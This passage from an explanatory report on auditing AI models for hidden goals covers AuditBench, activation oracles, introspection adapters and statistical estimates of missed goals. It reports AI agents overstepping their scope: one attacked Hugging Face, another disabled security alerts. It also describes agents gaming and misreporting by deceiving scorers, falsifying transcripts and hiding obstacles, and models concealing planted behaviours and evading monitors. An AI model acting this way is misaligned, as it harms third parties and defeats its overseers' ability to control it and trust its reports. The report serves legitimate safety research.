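A later method, *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the replicated model with the model from before its extra training. It collects the possible next words whose scores differ most between the two models. These included words related to at least a third of the 52 errors, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The words point to individual habits, and an auditor would still have to work out what those habits have in common. The method also needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the goal, and developers may not know which version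 that is if the goal developed gradually.

### AuditBench

A single model with one planted goal can't show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some are close to goals: one model has a hidden aim of getting users attached to it, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are habits, such as becoming more peppy as a conversation goes on or inventing citations about AI safety.

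The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. "Transcript models" learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and "document models" learned from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model to conceal its behaviour. The weaker form of this training had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. This produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

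Before the concealment training, transcript models confessed in about 9% of tests and document models in about 51%, as Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers tested 13 configurations and ran each one 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

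Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier. An agent that always included flattery and deference to users among its ten guesses would be right about two of the 14 behaviours without examining the model.

In the March results, the default agent, which could only chat, succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50%. The researchers later found a mistake in the training data for the strongly concealed models. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The table gives some of the corrected results.

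| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | The agent starts the model's answer, has it write the user's messages, or has it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Another model writes many varied prompts and answer openings | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | Another model sets up many conversations for the target to continue as the user | 53.2% |
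| Scaffolded text completion | Another model writes the openings of many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Petri | An automated auditor tries 106 prepared scenarios, and the agent can read the 50 most suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools generate 20 or 100 inputs at a time, run the model on all of them and give the agent every result. The agent can suggest a topic. These tools were much better than the unscaffolded versions, even though both use the same three techniques.

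Each of the other four configurations gave the agent a different tool: a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, or the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer of the network seems to predict. The tools that read or change the model's internals were most useful on document models with the weaker concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did worse on average with these tools than by chatting alone.

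Averaged across all the tools, agents identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on document models with weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% on transcript models with stronger concealment. On those transcript models, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in over 80% of runs on document models. Those models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, so they may reproduce some of that material when asked to continue a document. If a model developed a proxy goal from rewards, it would have no such descriptions to reproduce.

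### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. An auditor can use one without choosing a list of concepts first. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the following procedure:

1. They run the model they are investigating on some text and record its activations as a series of vectors.
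2. They write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder for each vector.
3. When the oracle reads a placeholder, they add the recorded vector v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

4. The oracle answers the question in ordinary language.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. In some examples, it answered questions about another model's instructions, or yes/no questions such as whether a film review was positive. In others, it predicted the words before or after the recorded text. None of the activations came from models with planted secrets.

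The researchers then tested the oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but have learned never to say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best other method that reads a model's internals. On three of the four kinds of auditing task, the best oracles matched or beat every other method.

These tasks are easier than finding an unknown goal, because the researchers could ask directly about a secret they knew existed. AuditBench instead gave agents the oracle's answers to one general question, asked at many points in 50 ordinary prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these answers were sometimes too general or noisy to be useful.

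An oracle can also learn to leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained some oracles on the models they would later examine, expecting this to make the oracles better at reading those models. For one group of models, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for an oracle trained on a model with the same secret word.

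The oracle didn't report the word, although the word could still be decoded from the oracle's own activations. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped tell one answer from another. A model's hidden goal might be present in the same way, so developers who train an oracle on the model they want to audit could teach the oracle to ignore that goal. An oracle's failure to mention a candidate goal is therefore not enough reason to remove it from the list.

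### When one tool made the difference

Some AuditBench models are skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. An agent that doesn't think to ask about legislation won't see this. In the March results, activation oracles raised the success rate on this behaviour from 0% to 88% for document models with weaker concealment. In the corrected results, the default agent found it in one of 16 runs, and other tools helped too:

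| Tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracles | 14 of 16 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 of 16 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 of 16 |

Sparse autoencoders helped because some active features were about AI governance and criticism of government systems. These features gave the agent a subject to ask about, though they didn't reveal the model's opinion. The agent then questioned the model on AI policy and found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

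In another behaviour, contextual optimism, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The default agent rarely found this, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, agents found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both of which had weaker concealment.

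When the model wrote messages as a user, it often introduced itself as someone from Anthropic. The agent then tried the same conversation with users from different AI companies and saw that the model treated them differently. Without that clue, an auditor would be unlikely to vary the user's employer. The clue was available because the training material mentioned these users, which may not happen with a goal that nobody planted.

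### From evidence to the right hypothesis

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by showing the tool's output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asking whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

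Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. For behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document models, agents with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often started the model's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway.

Tools can also distract agents with misleading results. Models under honesty steering often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and agents spent time investigating these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as the default agent did, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The default agent found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help agents find deference to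 users, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17.

The remaining cause is that an agent may see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model pretends to solve impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries directly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

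Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar problem when people used explanations of image classifiers. Recognising that evidence fits a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. A tool's score from a judge who knows the behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how many candidates the tool will add to a developer's list.

To draw up that list, though, the developer doesn't need every run to succeed. If an agent finds a behaviour in one run out of 16 on average, 16 runs have about a 64% chance of finding it at least once. The developer would then need to test the 160 guesses from those runs, including many duplicates and false leads. Running several tools separately may also help, since they tend to find different behaviours.

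### Training models to report their own behaviour

Another approach is to train models to describe what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained a single adapter, a small addition to the network, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They could attach the same adapter to a model with an unknown behaviour and ask the model what was unusual about itself.

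On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool in the same study. However, scaffolded text completion scored 58.0% in the corrected AuditBench results, so it isn't clear that the adapter is better.

The adapter was also tested on the Llama model that exploits reward models. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to get a high score. These answers would give a developer 16 entries for a candidate list, such as "puts chocolate in recipes", but not the goal that explains them and predicts what the model will do when it learns of a new error.

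In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues studied behaviours that a model already had before they trained the adapter. This is closer to the situation of a developer whose model picked up a proxy goal during its main training. The model reported two behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviours after training the adapter. Without the adapter, the rate was zero.

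Adapters also produce many false reports. A model that has none of the behaviours used in the adapter's training often still reports having one. This was clearest when Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama model.

### What planted behaviours can tell us

Many of the behaviours in these tests aren't goals. In AuditBench, for example, an auditor can succeed fully by reporting that a model "becomes more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on". An auditor looking for a proxy goal has to find an outcome that the model pursues across different situations. The 2025 game required this, but it used only one model.

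Auditors in these tests also know that the model has a hidden goal. In a real audit, deciding whether there is one is among the hardest decisions, because a model without a hidden goal may still seem to have one.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned an ordinary Llama 70B with no hidden goal planted in it. When they pressed it to name one, it often made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. A judge counted some of its answers as confessions to two AuditBench behaviours, wanting users to become attached to it (9% of answers) and self-promotion (6.5%).

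Suppose half of all models have a hidden goal, and an auditor always reports one when it exists but also invents one for 80% of the models that have none. Then only 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%, of the models it flags have a hidden goal. The developer learns little from such a report, because the chance was already 50% without it. The auditor's specific guesses could still be worth testing as candidates.

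Behaviours that researchers plant may also be unrealistically easy for auditing tools to find. Fine-tuning on examples of one behaviour changes the model in a narrow way, whereas a proxy goal in ordinary training develops along with everything else the model learns.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this matters. They trained small models to show three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods for each. They adjusted the training so that all versions showed the behaviour about equally often. One method worked the behaviour into the examples from an earlier stage of the model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.

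The ease with which the tools found a behaviour depended heavily on the training method. The behaviour was often harder to find in models trained with the more realistic method, and generally harder still in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. The other methods did not rank consistently across behaviours, tools and models, so one can't adjust AuditBench's success rates by a fixed amount.

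Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their ability to chat (0.61). In another collection, models trained to make yes/no decisions by a hidden rule sometimes did not explain their decisions when asked, because they had learned to answer with a single word.

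These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage caused the audits to fail. But they mean results from planted behaviours could underestimate a tool as well as overestimate it. The corrected AuditBench paper includes a limited check for damage. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests, though they sometimes went off topic or invented facts.

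### Behaviour that nobody planted

According to the Llama replication, methods from the 2025 game have since informed audits of models in actual use. AuditBench also gives a small, well-documented example of an audit finding something nobody had planted.

Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for strange behaviour other than the planted kind. It found that some models, after finishing an answer, went on to write the user's reply, often as a reaction to that answer. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger concealment training.

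The researchers traced the problem to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They retrained the models because of this mistake, and the share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in the worst affected model. The remaining cases were false alarms. The other strange behaviours the scan had flagged appeared in fewer than 1% of responses when the researchers tried to reproduce them.

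Finding this behaviour did not require anyone to suspect it in advance, and the researchers confirmed its cause by correcting the data. But the behaviour was a formatting error that anyone could see by reading the right transcripts, not a goal. Such a scan would not detect a proxy goal that calls for the same answers as the intended goal in every transcript.

AuditBench's scoring counts only the planted behaviour as correct, so it would also have marked a guess about the invented messages as wrong. The researchers note that they didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so some of the agents' guesses that were marked wrong may have correctly described behaviour that nobody planted.

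## Testing the candidates and estimating what is missing

The methods described so far can produce more candidates than a developer has time to test. For example, sixteen runs of an auditing agent could submit 160 guesses. The developer can get through a long list faster by choosing tests that divide it evenly. But the list may not include the goal that matters, so the developer also needs to know how much to trust a clean result.

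### Choosing tests that split the list

Suppose a developer has 16 candidates and considers them equally likely. Checking them one at a time would take about eight tests on average and 15 in the worst case. Four tests are enough if, in each test, half of the remaining candidates predict one result and half predict the other.

Real agents are less predictable than this. If candidate i has probability pᵢ, and an agent pursuing it would delete a test file with probability qᵢ, the information that the developer can expect from the test, in bits, is

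information = H(Σ pᵢqᵢ) − Σ pᵢH(qᵢ)

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). One bit is enough to halve the list. With four equally likely candidates, a test gives one bit if two of the goals always lead to deletion and the other two never do. If the probabilities are 90% and 10% instead, it gives 0.53 bits, so the developer needs about twice as many tests. If every goal gives a 50% chance of deletion, the test gives no information.

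In the file example, four features occurred together in training: the temporary label, the file's age, the scratch folder and the backup. A developer can use two test files to find out which one the agent responds to. File A is temporary and old, file B is temporary and in the scratch folder, and neither has any of the other features.

| The agent deletes files that | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
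| Have the temporary label | Deletes | Deletes |
| Are old | Deletes | Keeps |
| Are in the scratch folder | Keeps | Deletes |
| Have a backup | Keeps | Keeps |

The two results together identify the goal if it is one of these four. But if the agent actually deletes any file with at least two of the features, it would delete both test files, and the developer would conclude that it follows the label. Once deployed, the agent would delete old files in the scratch folder that nobody had labeled temporary.

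A third file, with only the temporary label, would expose the mistake. The one remaining candidate predicts that the agent will delete this file, so if it keeps the file, the agent's goal isn't on the list. The developer should therefore save some tests for situations in which all the surviving candidates predict the same choice, even though these tests can't distinguish between them.

A test that splits the candidates less evenly is sometimes more useful. Under the earlier criterion for an adequate list, the developer doesn't need to distinguish two goals if their differences are harmless. But a goal that could lead the system to destroy the only copy of a contract may be worth testing separately, even if that goal is unlikely.

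### Confirming a suspected goal

Suppose a candidate goal has a 5% probability of being right, and a test comes back positive 80% of the time if the candidate is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. A positive result raises the probability to about 30%. A second positive result raises it to 77% if the two tests' errors are independent, but adds nothing if both tests are wrong in exactly the same cases.

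The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. If the warehouse robot follows a truck to the wrong bay, it may have done so only because the truck blocked the robot's usual route. The developer could put the truck back and edit the truck feature in the robot's latent state. The edit might have other side effects, but it can't block a route.

Researchers may also see what they expect in ambiguous behaviour. If the robot slows down beside a truck, a researcher who suspects it has a goal involving trucks may think it is drawn to the truck, when it might only be avoiding a collision. To reduce this bias, researchers can write down the behaviour they expect from each candidate goal before running the test, and ask someone who doesn't know which goal is suspected to score the recordings.

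Testing a longer list of candidates also tends to produce more false findings. If a test wrongly supports 5% of false candidates, it will support about eight out of 160. Testing those eight again on fresh data should leave an average of 0.4 false findings.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) studies a similar problem in audits that search for descriptions of questions on which a language model makes many errors. Its method compares the real descriptions with meaningless decoys, then checks any discovery on data held out from the search. To measure false discoveries, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which broke any real connection between errors and descriptions. In an audit on the LongBench v2 test, the method with 100 decoys reported a discovery in 22.6% of shuffles and one confirmed on the held-out data in 8.4%. With 1,000 decoys, the rates fell to 9.8% and 3.7%. The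 paper doesn't claim that any number of decoys is safe in general.

A developer could use decoys for goals in the same way. For the warehouse robot, one might be "prefers bays on the left". If the judge rates 14 of 20 recordings as fitting the truck goal and 13 as fitting the decoy, the recordings are poor evidence for the truck goal. Stricter checks also reject some true candidates, so a dangerous candidate that fails one should stay on the list until a better test rules it out.

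### What a clean result is worth

After all this, the developer may have found nothing harmful. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the system has a harmful goal that isn't on the list, and let c be the catch rate, the share of such goals that the audit would find. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the system has such a goal after a clean result is

P(goal | clean) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

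If 100 of 1,000 systems have such a goal and an audit catches half of those 100, then 950 systems get a clean result, and 50 of those results (5.3%) are wrong. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of systems that have such a goal and the share of those that the audit catches.

| Probability before the audit | Audit catches 10% | Audit catches 50% | Audit catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
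| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

With a prior of 10%, a clean result from the weakest audit barely lowers the risk, while one from the strongest removes about nine tenths of it. False alarms make a clean result less reassuring, because fewer harmless systems pass. If the audit that catches half of harmful systems also flags 20% of harmless ones, the risk after a clean result is 6.5% instead of 5.3%.

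Repeating an audit helps only if the new audit can find goals that the last one missed. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having an unknown goal, and each audit catches half of such goals. If the audits are independent, that chance falls to 2.7% after two audits find nothing, and to about 0.01% after ten. But if half of the goals are easy to find and no existing method can detect the others, the chance falls to 5.3% after the first audit finds nothing and is still 5.3% after ten.

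Nobody has measured the catch rate for goals that arose naturally in training, and success rates on planted behaviours vary too much to be used as an estimate of it. To measure it, researchers would need a set of systems whose goals they had established in some other way.

Problems found after release could give a rough upper limit on the share of unintended goals that audits catch. If a developer found six unintended goals before release and users later found four more, the audits caught at most 60%, and less if others remain hidden. Some of the records needed for this estimate are now public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Researchers would also need to know which of these problems the developer's tests could have caught.

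### Estimating the number of unlisted candidates

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both have missed. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes it, biologists capture n₁ animals, tag and release them, and later capture n₂ more, of which n₁₂ already have tags. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second sample should roughly match the tagged share of the whole population, N:

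n₁₂ / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁n₂ / n₁₂

Researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a version with two inspectors, which needs the number of defects each found alone and the number both found.

Suppose two teams separately list candidate goals for the same agent. One lists 12, the other lists 10, and 6 candidates are on both lists.

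1. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.
2. The combined list has 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 candidates.
3. About four candidates are therefore missing from both lists.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. The usual margin of error runs from no missing candidates to about nine.

The estimate also depends on how strictly someone judges whether two entries are the same. One team might have written "wants high scores" and the other "wants to impress the reader of the report". If a strict judge finds only four matches, the estimate rises to 30 candidates, with 12 missing. If a lenient judge finds eight, the estimate is 15, with one missing. The teams should agree on the level of detail before they compare lists.

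Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because they make the estimate too low and don't show up in the data. Suppose there are 40 candidates, and 20 of them involve features that neither team would ever consider. The teams could still list 12 and 10 candidates from the other 20, with six in common. They would then estimate that four candidates are missing, when the true number is 24.

The estimate can be far too low even if each team could have thought of every candidate. Suppose ten candidates are obvious, so that each team has a 90% chance of naming each one, and 30 are obscure, with a 10% chance each. On average, each team lists 12 candidates, and 8.4 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 17, so the teams would think they were missing one or two candidates when they were actually missing about 24.

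Two teams of researchers who have read the same papers, or two copies of the same language model, are likely to share blind spots. A developer can reduce these shared blind spots by giving one team the training data and the other the model's internal features. But if the two methods tend to find different goals, the lists will overlap less than independent lists would, and the estimate of how many goals are missing will be too high. Because both teams may miss the same goals, a large overlap is weak evidence that the lists are complete, but a small overlap is a good reason to keep looking.

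When there are many lists, as with repeated runs of an auditing agent, the developer can use a method Chao published in 1984. If f₁ candidates appear on exactly one list and f₂ on exactly two, the usual estimate is that at least f₁² / (2f₂) candidates are missing. Suppose 16 runs produce 30 different candidates, 12 of them in only one run and six in exactly two. The same agent could then probably find at least 144 / 12 = 12 more.

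No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to an audit of an AI system's goals. The closest work may be *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Chao's method to estimate how many useful prompt changes a search has not yet found. According to the paper, the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same search could eventually find.

A developer may care more about how often users will run into a missing entry than about how many are missing. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates this frequency for software as s/n, where n is the number of recorded encounters with defects and s is the number of defects seen exactly once. A defect that accounts for a fraction p of encounters adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average estimate and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average true value, so the estimate can't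 be too low on average. In simulations with 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. The simulations used invented data because real bug reports don't record how many users encountered each bug.

If a developer examined 1,000 sessions with an agent and saw four kinds of misbehaviour only once each, the chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 0.4%. The estimate assumes that the next session comes from the same mix of situations as the first 1,000, and it ignores how harmful each kind is. A goal that leads to one disaster in a million sessions would add almost nothing to it.

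### What developers claim

AI developers don't usually state their conclusions in this form in public documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the company's August 2026 risk report. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk remained low for Anthropic's next major model in November. He also writes that such assessments come down to "vibes" after the company has gathered a lot of data.

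Anthropic's claim is about consequences. A developer could be right that the risk of catastrophe is low and still have missed one of the model's goals, because the model may lack the ability or the opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", citing a new set of evaluations and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. One evaluation tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers.

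The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same two models for a similar tendency before Astra's release, measuring how often they attacked simulated software suppliers without authorisation (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack (AI Security Institute) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

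Astra looks much safer than Sol in the first test but much more dangerous in the second. Both results could be accurate, since the situations differ. If so, "goes beyond its authorised scope" is too broad a candidate, and the developer should split it until each version predicts which situations trigger the behaviour. In some of the institute's tests, Astra continued even after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was forbidden but harmless.

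OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. The fixed tests cover only known problems in selected environments, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Russian-language account of the post. Audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

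Monitoring can catch behavior that a list of candidate goals leaves out. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, describes an agent inside OpenAI that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent decided that this included monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A developer writing tests for obedience might not think of this case, because the agent was following the instruction too broadly. The summary also reports OpenAI's view that reasons for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

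### When the model knows it is being tested

A language model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. The CoinRun agent doesn't have this problem, since it has no concept of a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

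A clean audit result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose an audit catches 80% of harmful goals when the model doesn't recognise the test and 10% when it does. If the model never recognises the test, a clean result lowers the probability of a harmful goal from 10% to 2.2%. If it recognises 70% of tests, the catch rate drops to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 7.1%. A developer who relied on an 80% catch rate measured on a less aware model would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about three.

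Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The RBC-Ukraine account mentions OpenAI research on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will evaluate it. Models that did more of this followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, possibly because they took the warnings less seriously when nothing real was at stake. The AI Security Institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced Astra's behaviour in its tests, though it still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

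This problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He adds that the earlier model was often aware of tests without mentioning it, so counting the times a model says it is being tested underestimates how often it is aware.

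A developer can make tests more realistic or replay real tasks as OpenAI did in its simulation. Neither helps much with a schemer, because a real opportunity to seize power is hard to imitate and unlikely to appear among ordinary coding tasks. The catch rate is therefore probably lowest for some of the most harmful goals.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of what it found in internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, exceeded its authorised scope without checking with the user, and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

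This is good evidence that a developer can find serious problems before release and act on them. But the tests measured tendencies that OpenAI already knew to look for, so they provide little evidence about its ability to find unlisted ones. They also don't identify the goal behind the behaviour. An agent whose goal is to finish the task by any means might exceed its scope and hide it, and so might an agent whose goal is only to make the user think it has finished. Testing the agent on a task that it can't complete but could easily pretend to have completed would help distinguish these two goals.

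Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. This suggests one candidate cause: training rewarded persistence, and the model extended it too far. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. After that training, the next round of tests could find no problems only because the model had learned to pass them. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 models were still more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

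### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages through a shared software repository. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

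METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' motives with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, though an obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers.

The incident happened to include a situation that could distinguish between candidate goals. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. An agent that wanted only the answer could have stopped there. But these agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would reveal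 how the scorer worked.

It is harder to tell whether each agent wanted to pass its own task or wanted the whole group to pass. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, which suggests that they cared about the group. But other agents often recruited volunteers that had little budget left, and reminded some that they had already seen the flag and so had no score to lose. An agent that cared only about its own score might also have volunteered under those conditions. METR found a general inclination to help "peers" in the agents' written reasoning, which is some evidence that they cared about the group.

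METR's evidence came from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, which METR could compare with what they did. But METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse this material, and describes them as often unreliable. It estimated that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with transcripts under a narrow definition of interest, and around 50% under looser ones. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though METR saw only small tests of the technique. METR couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't change the scoring rules and see whether that model's behaviour changed to match.

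### Whether the goal was on a published list

Mallen and Shlegeris had already listed the general kind of goal, reward-seeking, among the motivations that training favours, and Kokotajlo had included it among his six hypotheses. There was also evidence from real models. METR had reported in May that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Some agents had searched for hidden test cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on June 26, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, introduce the Sol, Terra and Luna models, but the main model in the attack was a different, internal one.

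None of the forecasts or experiments described earlier lists "find out how the scorer works, even by attacking another company". A developer could not have predicted this from "seek a high score" without also knowing that the agents had impossible tasks, could communicate, and believed that the scorer read their transcripts. That belief was false, because OpenAI hadn't implemented the check. METR thinks the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had generated. The case is an example of Bellot and colleagues' point that predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing its beliefs as well as its goal.

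The entry "seeks a high score" did not meet the earlier criterion for this use of the system, because it fits both submitting the flag and attacking Hugging Face. A more useful entry would have been "when a task seems impossible, looks for a way to deceive the scorer, including outside the test environment". A developer could have tested this with an impossible task and a decoy server that appeared to hold information about scoring.

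OpenAI later drew on the incident for a test of whether models exceed their authorised target, so this entry did get onto a list, but only after the attack. METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent researchers to examine such causes, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the misbehaviour. The answer would help developers decide whether to list the behaviour as a reaction to impossible tasks or as a goal that could appear in ordinary work too.
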